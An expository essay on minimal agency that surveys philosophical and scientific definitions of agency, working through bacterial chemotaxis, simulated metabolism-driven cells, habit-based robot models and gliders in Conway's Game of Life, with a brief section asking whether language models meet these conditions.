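# Minimal agency: whether a small system can have it, and what its absence would show

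## What minimal agency means and how it could be absent

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being or system that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry points out that in the broadest sense agency is nearly everywhere, because anything that causes a change in something else can be said to act on it. Acid acts on metal in this sense. Philosophers and scientists usually mean something narrower. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviews eight definitions from artificial intelligence, robotics and theoretical biology and finds that they share the idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm.

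Adult humans fit that description easily, but simpler things are harder to judge. Barandiaran and colleagues ask about a small wheeled robot that roams an arena, a primitive cell that pumps ions out through its membrane, a bird that glides on the wind, and the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease. Minimal agency is the least that a system must have to count as an agent under a stated definition, and researchers in several fields have tried to specify it.

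### An existence claim with two variables

To claim that a small system can be an agent is to claim that some system within constraints C meets conditions A, written ∃x (C(x) ∧ A(x)). An investigator sets the constraints in advance, such as limits on the system's size, its material, the way it changes over time or the parts it may have. The conditions come from a theory of agency. To deny the claim is to assert that every system within the constraints fails at least one of the conditions, written ∀x (C(x) → ¬A(x)), which is a much stronger claim than that nobody has found such a system yet.

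Whether any system in a class C can have agency depends on both C and A, the conditions that agency requires. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) uses the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, to show how verdicts on agency vary by discipline. In a maze with food at several points, the slime mould sends tubes down every path, withdraws from the ones that lead nowhere, and ends up with the shortest route between the food sources. Suppose C is "single cells without a nervous system". If A requires only a target state and negative feedback (a process that shrinks any departure from the target), which is roughly the control theorist's standard, the answer is yes, because the slime mould qualifies. If A requires working memory, a mental representation of the goal and reasoning about alternative routes, the standard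 that Hallgren ascribes to cognitive science, the answer is no, because on that account single cells lack all three. If C is then widened to include animals with brains, the answer is yes even under these stricter conditions, because humans meet them. Hallgren's portraits of the disciplines are stylised, and individual cognitive scientists surely differ, but the example needs only two lists of conditions that give different answers for the same system.

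The word "minimal" is itself ambiguous. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, the philosopher Alvaro Moreno separates the simplest known agent from the simplest agent that could exist, whether built or arising in a hypothetical origin of life. Researchers can find the first by looking through existing organisms for the simplest one that qualifies. Finding the second is a more radical project, because they have to work out the simplest materials and the simplest organisation that could produce agency at all. The two senses put different things into C in the existence claim, so an absence in one does not carry over to the other. Even if biologists showed that no known organism simpler than a bacterium is an agent, a simpler agent might still be possible. Moreno argues that laboratory synthesis alone is not enough to study the possible agent. Researchers also need the history of how living things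 came to produce agents, both to make sense of paradoxical cases and to learn how to build artificial ones.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, studies "agents as they could be" in an abstract setting rather than a biological one. The setting is finite multivariate Markov chains, which are sets of variables that change in steps. The next values depend only on the present ones, sometimes with some randomness. Biehl is responding to the worry that if the laws of nature determine everything that happens, there seems to be nothing left for an agent to make happen. A toy universe with roughly the same laws everywhere is enough to examine that worry, so Biehl leaves out real physics, even the notion of energy. That choice fixes C. For A, Biehl adopts the requirement from the literature that agents act, perceive and pursue goals.

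### Where agency begins

Most of the disagreement is over A, and much of it comes from the choice of starting point. Modern philosophy of action, which took shape with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, starts from human intentional action. On the standard theory, which grew out of Davidson's work, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. A man turns on the light because he wants to see and believes that the switch will help. If he also alerts a burglar, that is his action too, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light", but he did not alert the burglar intentionally.

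Davidson thought that a creature needs language to have the relevant mental states, so only humans could have them. Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, rejects the suggestion that the dispute is merely verbal, so that whether any animals are agents depends only on how many capacities we build into the definition. On her reading, Davidson starts from the same everyday notion of intentional agency as everyone else and argues that nobody can coherently imagine it without the capacity to have beliefs and to ascribe them to others. That is a substantive claim that may be false, and Steward thinks it is too strong. She agrees that only agents can have beliefs or desires, but she sees no reason why every agent must have beliefs.

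Steward draws part of her evidence from infants. In an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, as if they expected it to pursue a goal efficiently and were surprised when it didn't. Most psychologists think children this age cannot yet ascribe beliefs to anyone, so the result supports Steward's claim that people have a concept of agency that does not involve belief. It doesn't show which things are agents, since a circle in an animation has no goals.

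In 1978, Harry Frankfurt attacked the starting point more directly, using the example of a spider. A spider walking across a table directs the movements of its legs. If someone drags it along, its legs may also move, but that movement merely happens to it. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* explain that Frankfurt takes this contrast to be the same one we draw between what a person does and what happens to a person. If so, what makes something an action cannot depend on faculties that spiders lack, such as forming intentions or acting for reasons.

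The argument works only if spiders lack intentions, and a further set of notes, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, raises the question of whether we can be sure that they do. A defender of the standard theory could keep it by granting that spiders have simple intentions, but Davidson could not grant this because of his views on language. One could also deny that the two contrasts are the same, and say that the spider and the human each show a distinct kind of activity. Frankfurt also objected that the standard theory leaves out the agent's guidance of a movement while it is under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists half a dozen defenders of the theory who have since argued that it can account for guidance.

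Tyler Burge's "primitive agency" probably extends to even simpler organisms, including single-celled ones such as paramecia, which swim by beating the fine hairs on their surface. *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon 2019) quotes and examines the account in detail. Burge begins with examples that seem wholly active, such as swimming, eating, mating and navigating. He suggests, while saying that this is not a definition, that all of them are coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that issues from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from a subsystem. On this account a muscle spasm is not behaviour, because it belongs to only a part of the body, whereas shivering and coughing are behaviour but passive.

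Pollon objects that no observation could show Burge's account to be wrong. It is unclear, for example, what the central capacities of a paramecium are, since it has no brain. Pollon argues that on the most straightforward biological readings, all behaviour counts as action, which removes the distinction Burge wanted. When Pollon adjusts the reading to fit Burge's examples, action again requires mental representation, which Burge meant to avoid. The objection matters for any claim that a system lacks agency, because conditions that fit every possible observation cannot rule anything out. Pollon instead proposes a condition that observation could refute. An organism shows basic agency when it moves through its environment toward the best overall place to be, given several competing needs. He finds such behaviour in a freshwater alga and in the tiny crustacean *Daphnia pulex*.

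Others who start from simple systems want them to replace people as the model case of agency. *Why people are atypical agents* proposes insects and other simple systems governed by feedback as the prototypes, with people as agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are. Fulda places bacteria between machines and thinking agents, because they are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that thinking agents have. Fulda concludes that agency need not presuppose cognition.

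The dispute is still open. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. Someone who starts from Davidson can list what a bacterium lacks but can say little about what it has. Pacherie then asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to be genuine agency. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still centres on intentional human action as an exercise of reason, though it notes that other traditions question that focus.

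### Five families of theory

Proposed conditions for minimal agency fall roughly into five families. Self-maintenance theories define an agent as a system that keeps itself in existence by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues propose a theory of this kind with three conditions: the system marks itself off from its surroundings (individuality), modulates its exchanges with them (interactional asymmetry), and can succeed or fail by a standard of its own (normativity).

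According to interpretation theories, agency depends on an observer. A thing counts as an agent when an observer can successfully predict what it does by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known source of this view. Hallgren builds on it by treating talk of a system's memory or goals as a way to compress a description without losing predictive power.

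In theories of causal adaptation, the test for agency is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A person who knows that a switch no longer works stops pressing it, but a stone would roll down a slope the same way no matter what effect reaching the bottom had.

In deliberation theories, a system must have a world-model, which is an internal structure it can use to predict the consequences of possible actions, and it must choose among those actions based on its predictions. Long-term planning is the obvious example, and philosophers find it the hardest kind of behaviour to explain without mental representations.

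The remaining family of accounts defines an agent as a system that acts as it does because of the reasons it has. The standard theory belongs to this family, since it requires the same beliefs and desires both to justify an action from the agent's point of view and to cause it.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for agency if every agent meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. Several conditions can each be necessary but sufficient only together. Barandiaran and colleagues propose their three conditions as good candidates for such a set, and they are prepared to revise their definition in light of experiments and models.

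If Frankfurt's spider acts without intentions, then intentions are not necessary for action. Davidson himself supplied a case against sufficiency. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a second man on his rope, and forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His mental states caused exactly the movement that they would have justified, yet he did not let go intentionally. This is why the standard theory says that mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", and explaining what that way is remains the theory's most persistent problem.

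Biehl defines an entity as a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living organisms plausibly fit this definition, since half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also fit but are not agents, so being an entity is not sufficient for agency. Biehl also formally defines action and perception, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. An investigator can therefore use these conditions to rule out a system that is not an entity, does not act or does not perceive, but cannot use them to confirm that any system is an agent.

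To show that a system is not an agent, we have to show that it fails a necessary condition for agency. A system that fails a merely sufficient condition may still qualify in some other way. For example, if the standard theory is an account of all agency, then beliefs and desires are necessary, and a creature without them is not an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on agency also describes a more modest reading, on which the theory covers only intentional agency and leaves room for more basic kinds. On that reading, finding that a program has no beliefs would show only that it lacks intentional agency.

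The terms in a condition must also be defined before anyone can say that a system fails it. For instance, a well-known textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts anything as an agent if it can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such definitions leave words like "perceive" and "act" unexplained, even though the dispute is about whether the system acts at all.

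### Three routes to an absence

Once the constraints C and the conditions A are fixed, there are three ways to argue that nothing within C meets A. The most direct is to search for a system that does and fail to find one. Investigators test systems within C against A, either one by one or by having a computer generate them. For example, they might test every pattern up to a certain size in a simulated grid, or only a sample, and find no agent.

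An ablation starts with a system that meets the conditions for minimal agency. The experimenter removes one component, holds the rest fixed, and repeats the test. In a simulated bacterium, the component might be the link between its chemical sensors and its means of swimming. If the altered system fails, this is evidence that the original system's agency depended on the missing component, and the experimenter can then ask whether any system without such a component could be an agent.

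In an impossibility proof, the author states the constraints and the conditions as exact premises, assumes that some system satisfies both, and derives a contradiction without examining any individual system. The constraints might be the laws of a physical theory, and the conditions might be a list of things that a deliberating agent must be able to do.

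## A bacterium and a simulated cell

Barandiaran and colleagues base their theory of agency on simple living things, and their clearest example of an agent is a swimming bacterium. They support their three conditions for agency (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) with cases that meet some of the conditions but fail others.

### The three conditions and their counterexamples

A gas in a container fails the individuality condition because only the container marks it off from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Even a clock, whose parts are physically attached, counts as one thing mainly because people use it to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer in this way, because the observer is also an agent and would need another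 observer to draw its own boundary, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces and repairs its own parts, including the membrane around them.

Interactional asymmetry is harder to define. The idea that an agent supplies the energy for what it does fits a cell pumping ions out through its membrane. It fits less well with a gliding bird, which takes most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. A statistical test for whether changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings would have trouble distinguishing a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it. Only the diver is acting, but the two are in nearly the same physical situation except for a split second at the edge.

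Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each side influences the other. The variable p stands for some of the conditions in Q, and its equation is asymmetrical, since the state of the system changes p during some period T. The diver's muscles, for example, change her situation from standing on rock to falling through air, and after that gravity causes almost all of her motion. An agent must modulate its situation systematically and repeatedly, but not necessarily all the time.

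A cell undergoing passive osmosis fails only this condition. The cell maintains itself, and the flow across its membrane may bring its sugar concentration to a level it needs, but the flow is ordinary diffusion that the cell does nothing to control. A kitten warmed by its mother fails in the same way. It has to stay warm to survive, so the warming meets a norm of the kitten's own, but its mother does the warming.

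The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease do not meet the normativity condition. She is an individual, and her body produces the tremors, but they cannot succeed or fail by any norm that she generates. A planet doesn't meet the condition either, because it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

No matching counterexample lacks individuality but meets the other two conditions. The gas fails all three, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that asymmetry and normativity would make little sense without an individual to which they could apply. This creates a small problem for their list, because they also say that no two of the conditions are sufficient without the third. If asymmetry and normativity both presuppose individuality, any system that meets those two is already an individual, so the two would be sufficient. The individuality condition still settles which system we are asking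 about, but no experiment could remove individuality and leave the other two in place.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a type of organisation that would produce all three features. In this fuller definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if isolated. The network needs certain environmental conditions to continue, and it modulates its exchanges with the environment in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes. The definition includes nothing about chemistry or life. Barandiaran and colleagues think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they allow that the processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits.

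### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

*Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When they turn in one direction, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When one or more of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles", which points it in a new, more or less random direction. Without a stimulus, the cell tumbles about once a second.

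When the cell swims toward more sugar, receptors in its membrane bind more of it, which switches off an enzyme attached to them. In less than a second, the level of a signalling protein that triggers tumbling drops, and the run continues for longer. Other enzymes then reset the receptors to the new sugar level, so the cell keeps responding to changes whether sugar is scarce or plentiful. When the cell swims the wrong way, it returns to its usual rate of tumbling. Since runs in the right direction last longer, the cell drifts toward the sugar. This movement along a chemical gradient is called chemotaxis. An observer sees the cell climbing a gradient in space, but as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, the cell can detect only a concentration that rises and falls over time.

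The bacterium meets the individuality condition because its metabolism produces its membrane, receptors and flagella, and the enzymes that make them. It meets the asymmetry condition because it changes how often it tumbles, which affects the concentrations it encounters next. If a current carried the same cell to the same sugar, the cell would benefit just as much but would not have acted.

Normativity is less straightforward. The cell needs sugar to keep its metabolism going, so the metabolism sets a standard by which swimming toward sugar can succeed or fail. But in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments suggesting that metabolism does not directly control where *E. coli* swims. The bacteria were attracted to some chemicals that they cannot digest, but not to some that they digest readily, and some mutants could no longer swim toward chemicals that they could still digest.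 The receptors seemed to steer the cell whether or not the chemical benefited it.

The bacterium in Barandiaran and colleagues' table of cases performs chemotaxis that depends on metabolism, and they judge that it meets all three conditions. It is less clear what they should say about a cell that swims toward a chemical it cannot use. We could call the swimming a mistake, which would fit the idea that agents can fail. Read literally, however, the fuller definition requires a modulation to contribute to the system's maintenance, and swimming toward a useless chemical contributes nothing. On that reading, the cell would be an agent only when it succeeds. The definition works better if the modulation has to help in general rather than on each occasion, but then someone has to specify the range of environments over which it must help.

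Later experiments linked swimming more closely to metabolism. In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the digestion of an attractant abolishes attraction only to that chemical. Researchers have also found that some chemotaxis in *E. coli* depends on metabolism, including movement toward glycerol, which Adler had listed among the chemicals that do not attract the bacterium.

### A simulated cell steered by its metabolism

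These findings led Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, to ask how little machinery a cell needs if its metabolism does the steering. In Moreno's terms, this moves the inquiry from the simplest known agent toward the simplest possible one. Their simulated bacterium has no receptors and no signalling pathway. It has a metabolism reduced to one overall reaction:

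m + e + x → 2x + w

A catalyst x helps a material resource m and an energy source e react to make more of the catalyst and some low-energy waste w. The reaction is autocatalytic, meaning that its product speeds up its own production. The simulation splits it into two steps, in which the catalyst binds one resource and then reacts with the other. The catalyst also breaks down over time, so the metabolism fades without fresh resources. Egbert and colleagues chose free energies for each chemical and derived the reaction rates from them, which keeps the invented chemistry consistent with thermodynamics.

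Metabolism affects movement only through the probability that the cell tumbles, which at each step is proportional to the concentration of the catalyst x. A well-fed cell makes a lot of catalyst, so it tumbles almost constantly and stays roughly where it is. A starving cell tumbles less, so it runs further and explores. In this strategy, called selective stopping, the cell wanders until it reaches a place that is good enough and then stops. *E. coli* instead extends its runs when conditions improve.

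In most of the experiments, Egbert and colleagues spread 100 cells evenly over a square 200 units wide. The cells started with a low metabolite concentration of 0.05; concentrations in the model typically ranged from 0 to 2. When a single source supplied both resources, at a peak concentration of 1.0, the cells gathered around it in ten runs of the simulation.

Egbert and colleagues then added a second pair of resources everywhere at a concentration of 0.5. The cells could live on the new pair just as well, and they stopped gathering around the original source. The background supply kept their catalyst high enough that they tumbled in place instead of moving toward the richer area. Biologists had reported the same effect in real bacteria.

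The next experiment is the most informative about agency. Egbert and colleagues placed one pair of resources in the upper right corner and another in the lower right, and cells gathered at both. Halfway through, they added a chemical that blocked the digestion of one pair. The cells left that corner and kept gathering at the other. The food they left was still there, and a cell steered by receptors for it would have stayed. The simulated cells left because the food no longer supported their metabolism.

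A poison had a similar effect. Egbert and colleagues introduced a metabolic inhibitor, with a peak concentration of 5.0, into an environment with plenty of food everywhere. The cells moved away from it even though they had no sensor for it. The inhibitor slowed production of the catalyst, so nearby cells tumbled less and ran until they were out of range.

In a further experiment, a cell's response depended on its past. Cells could use the food on the right side of the square only if they had first picked up another ingredient from a strip on the left. Once a cell had wandered through the strip, the food on the right began to attract it. The final environment combined two resources, whose concentrations rose in perpendicular directions, with a patch of poison. Egbert and colleagues plotted the final positions of 5,000 cells from 50 runs. The cells collected where the combined effect of everything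 around them allowed the metabolism to run well enough, rather than where either resource, or the two together, was most plentiful.

Egbert and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept rather than a description of how any real species swims. There is some evidence that real cells could work this way. Fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor of *E. coli* and makes tumbling more likely, as x does in the model. *E. coli* also shows some chemotaxis after researchers remove most of its usual signalling pathway.

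### Can a habit supply the norm?

If the definition does not require chemistry, something other than metabolism should be able to supply the norm. This matters for robotics, because engineers have found it very hard to build a robot that produces its own body. In 2003 Di Paolo suggested looking instead for self-maintaining patterns of behaviour, such as a habit in which each repetition makes the next more likely.

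In one computational model of this idea, a simple robot has an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium". The robot's sensor readings and motor commands at any moment define a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves, the medium records each point it passes through and the direction of change there. When the robot later comes near a recorded point, the record pushes the motors to repeat what they did before. Records fade with time but strengthen with each visit. Patterns that keep bringing the robot back to the same states therefore sustain themselves, and others die out.

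Under the three conditions, the candidates for agency in this model are particular self-maintaining structures within the simulation, not the robot. The parts of such a structure depend on one another, which gives it individuality. It drives the motors and so affects what the robot senses next, which gives it asymmetry. It needs the robot to keep returning to certain states, so it has a condition it can fail to meet. When the environment changes, some of these structures adapt in ways that benefit their own viability.

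This is enough for a norm of the same form as the bacterium's, since in both cases the activity must continue in a certain way or what depends on it will disappear. It also distinguishes a habit from a tremor, because a tremor's effects are not what sustain it. The comparison with chemotaxis suggests a stricter test. A habit might persist through a change in its environment only because its usual response happens to suit the new conditions, much as a bacterium steered by receptors survives when the chemicals it approaches happen to be food. Or the habit might respond to its own weakening, as the simulated cell responds to a drop in its catalyst. Only the second kind of habit regulates itself by its own norm, as metabolism-based chemotaxis does.

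Even then, a habit's norm may conflict with the norms of the body that carries it out. Someone who bites their nails maintains the habit but damages their fingers. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, because they expect most natural agents to involve several self-maintaining systems at different levels. In the robot, however, only the habit's survival is at stake, because the robot will persist whether or not the habit does. Critics also argue that models of this kind are too minimal to explain intelligent behaviour and need growing networks of habits. That is a fair criticism where intelligence is concerned, but it doesn't show that a single habit falls short of minimal agency.

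In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Christian Guckelsberger and Christoph Salge suggest a norm that requires neither metabolism nor habit. An artificial agent could value "empowerment", which is roughly how much its actions can influence what it later senses. The measure depends on the agent's own body and not on an outside task. But a designer still has to build in the rule that more empowerment is better, whereas a habit that fails to sustain itself disappears without anyone scoring it.

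### Does a simulated metabolism maintain anything?

A critic can object that the simulated bacterium maintains nothing. The model assumes a membrane that the reaction does not produce. Movement uses no energy, and the cells never use up the food around them. Because the cell runs by default and the catalyst only causes tumbling, a cell whose metabolism has almost stopped will keep swimming, in straighter lines than before. A real cell in that state would stop moving. By the fuller definition, the parts of an autonomous system should break down when the network fails, but the simulated cell's body and motor keep working without it.

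Egbert and colleagues provide more evidence for the critic. They report that autocatalysis is not strictly necessary for the chemotaxis and that a simpler reaction would have reproduced much of the same behaviour. The cells would still find the food without self-production, so their behaviour alone cannot show that they maintain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues would agree, since they argue that we have to examine a system's internal organisation before we call it an agent.

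A defender can reply that the missing parts could be added, and some of them have been. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, uses a related model in which the cell can die. Let a be the concentration of metabolites and f the concentration of food. With Egbert's rate constants filled in, the metabolism follows the equation

da/dt = 0.5fa² − 0.075a³ − a

where the terms stand for production from food, the reverse reaction, and decay. The cell is dead if a reaches 0, and it bursts if a reaches 8. If the food level is fixed below about 1.10, production can never keep up with decay and the cell dies. Between that level and 1.45, the cell can survive indefinitely if it starts with enough metabolites. Above 1.45, every cell eventually starves or bursts unless the food level changes.

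If f stays at 1.2, the equation has a stable state at a ≈ 5.6 and a tipping point at a ≈ 2.4, so a cell that starts at 3 will recover and one that starts at 2 will die. Egbert calls the states from which a cell survives without any change in its food "viable" and the others "precarious". A cell in a precarious state may still save itself by changing its food supply, for example by swimming elsewhere.

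This also shows why steering by the environment alone can fail. A cell that always seeks a food level of 1.2 will die if it starts with a at 2, although a temporary move to richer surroundings could save it. Egbert found that behaviour based only on metabolism also fails in some survivable situations, and that a cell with a simple mechanism for switching between the two strategies survives more starting conditions than a cell using either one alone.

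The later model resolves the complaint that nothing is at stake in the simulation, but the critic can still object that the computer running it does not depend on the simulated metabolites, and that the memory storing a dead cell is in no worse condition than the memory storing a living one. Whether this matters depends on the constraints in the existence claim. If those constraints allow simulated processes, a sufficiently complete model, with a membrane produced by its metabolism and movement that uses energy, could satisfy the definition. If they allow only physical systems that keep themselves going, no simulation qualifies. The 2010 model falls short on either reading because its boundary and its means of movement do not depend on its metabolism.

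### Whose norm is it?

Another objection also applies to real bacteria. A biologist who says that a cell "ought" to find sugar may be reading her own concern for survival into a chemical process. *Situated Agency* (McGann, 2014), which discusses the three conditions in connection with human action, raises the general question of whether agency is essential to certain systems or only something we ascribe to them.

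Defenders can point out that no observer decides where the tipping point lies. At a food level of 1.2, a cell with too few metabolites will die. Nor does an observer have to tell the cell which chemicals are good for it. *Behavioral metabolution*, by Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, describes the link between metabolism and behaviour as an intrinsic, on-the-spot evaluation of a new situation. When a simulated cell flees a poison that none of its ancestors met, the evaluation is the poison's effect on its metabolism. Egbert's doctoral thesis, *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, develops the same idea, calling such behaviour "self-sensitive" and giving the example of an organism that continues what it has been doing as long as it is healthy.

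These replies show that the facts about survival are objective, but they don't yet show that survival is the cell's standard. The equation has one stable state in which the cell is alive and another in which it is dead, and the mathematics doesn't make one a success and the other a failure. Part of the standard in the model also comes from Egbert, who added the rule that the cell bursts at 8 because otherwise a cell could do well by growing as fast as possible.

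Barandiaran and colleagues answer by returning to individuality. Once the cell is dead, there is no longer a system for which that state could be good or bad. The cell stays alive only by continuing to do what maintains it, and they think this makes continuing the cell's own norm. Barandiaran later broadened the claim in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), arguing that self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium involve a distinct form of causality, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

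This is a workable account of what it means for a norm to belong to a system. It won't persuade someone who thinks a norm requires more than a condition for continued existence, because a candle flame also lasts only as long as it melts and draws up more wax. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude the flame if it does not regulate its exchanges adaptively, but then a system has norms because of its adaptive regulation, not merely because it can cease to exist. The claim that a bacterium has norms of its own is therefore strongest where its metabolism steers its movement, and weakest for the kind of chemotaxis Adler described.

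### Language models under the same definition

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They conclude that a language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It fails the normativity condition because it does not generate its own norms or goals, and it partly fails the asymmetry condition because it is not the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment. They describe ChatGPT instead as an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can take part in conversation without being an autonomous agent. Their conclusion applies to language models of that date and does not rule out agency in every program. The revised version, published in a journal in 2025, also considers models that use tools,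 including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The asymmetry objection is weaker for systems that work for long periods without a new prompt, and a system that stores notes for later use is affected by its own earlier output. But neither development gives a system goals of its own or makes the processes that run it depend on what it does. To show that such a system is an agent under this definition, someone would have to find a pattern in its activity that maintains itself, as the robot's habits are supposed to, and show that the system regulates its exchanges in order to preserve that pattern.

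## Moving patterns in cellular automata

Egbert and colleagues gave their simulated cell a membrane and a way to swim, and neither depended on its metabolism. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares, each in some state, with one rule that updates every square according to the states of the squares around it. Unlike that model, it has no built-in bodies, sensors or motors, so anything in it that holds together and moves must arise from the rule and the starting arrangement.

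### The glider's cycle

The mathematician John Conway invented the best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life, which Gardner described for general readers in *The Game of Life, Part I* (1970). Each square is on or off and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) divides the rule into deaths, survivals and births. A square that is on turns off if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise stays on. A square that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All squares update at the same time.

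The glider is the smallest pattern that travels under this rule. It has five squares on, and according to LifeWiki's *Glider*, Richard Guy discovered it in 1969. Here is one cycle, with # for a square that is on:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
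. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0, the top square and the lower-left square each have only one neighbour on, so both turn off. The empty square at the left of the second row and the empty square below the middle of the third row each touch exactly three squares that are on, so both turn on. Each later step also turns two squares off and two on. After four steps, the original shape is back, one square lower and one square to the right, though the squares themselves have not moved.

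### Where the glider ends

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has studied the glider for two decades. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) he proposed it as a toy model of autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for systems that produce themselves. In an autopoietic system, such as a living cell, the processes make the components that keep those same processes going.

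To say whether a glider is such a system, we need to know which squares belong to it. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer includes the five squares that are on and the off squares surrounding them, which he treats as the glider's boundary. He includes the off squares because the pattern can't continue without them: the five on squares make the right transitions only if the squares around them are off, since one stray on square would change the counts.

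Beer also checked all 512 ways of filling a three-by-three block of squares and found 16 that behave as gliders. They come in two forms, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. Each form can point in four directions and has a mirror image. An undisturbed glider alternates between wedge and rocket.

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, a later paper by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), maps the processes that make up a glider. A process is one application of the rule, which turns a square on or off or leaves it as it was. The map has 352 processes and 5,912 links between them. A link means that the result of one process helps to make another possible. Of the processes, 320 belong to a closed network, and the other 32 produce "waste" squares that the glider leaves behind as it moves.

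This is a precise way to meet the individuality condition, but much simpler patterns also meet it. Beer applied the same analysis to the block, a two-by-two square that never changes, and to the blinker, a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical. Both count as autopoietic. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) adopts the working hypothesis that every stable, oscillating or travelling pattern in the Game of Life is autopoietic. If so, self-production of this kind is little help in identifying which patterns might be agents.

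### Sixteen million disturbances

A glider and its boundary have 24 squares immediately around them. Each can be on or off, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer tried every one on two of the glider's 16 configurations, a wedge and a rocket, in an otherwise empty grid, and recorded whether a glider was still there one step later. He used symmetry to get the results for the other 14.

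| Form | Survives, next state as in an empty grid | Survives, next state altered | All survivable surroundings | Share that destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 8,320 | 64,120 | 72,440 | 99.57% |
| Rocket | 15,456 | 7,040 | 22,496 | 99.87% |

The surroundings a glider can survive fall into six classes according to how they change it. Two have no effect. The other four put the glider into a different state from the one it would otherwise have reached, and three of those also change its direction.

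Beer could derive the members of each class by counting neighbours. Two classes reverse the glider's direction. For a disturbance to belong to the smaller one, a certain square in the glider must stay off. Three of its neighbours are already on, which would normally turn it on, so its only undecided neighbour, which lies in the surroundings, must also be on to bring the count to four. Similar constraints on the other squares leave 8,192 surroundings in this class. The other class that reverses a wedge has 34,816.

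Most gliders that survive one step do not last much longer. Beer let the surroundings evolve by the same rule and followed the 72,440 cases in which the wedge survived the first step. Only 4,458 survived the second step, 2,362 survived to the fifth, and 2,241 lasted beyond the tenth, which is about one in 7,500 of the original surroundings. After the second step, every survivor was back in its normal cycle. These gliders withstood only one or two disturbances before moving through space that no longer affected them.

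A complete count quickly becomes impractical for larger surroundings, because the next ring adds 32 squares. In a sample of such cases, Beer found one glider that went through a series of disturbances, one of which reversed its direction, before it broke up. Another left a block behind and then travelled on forever. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) instead shrank the grid until he could work out every possible life of a glider in it.

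### Persisting without regulating

The glider can continue or disintegrate, as a bacterium can live or die. It is less clear whether the glider meets the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency.

There is a good case for treating a glider as an individual, although the observer chooses what counts as its survival. Beer and colleagues treat a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even for a moment. They acknowledge that someone could instead count it as surviving if it re-forms at once, and that this would change which disturbances are fatal. The glider's network of processes does not depend on that choice.

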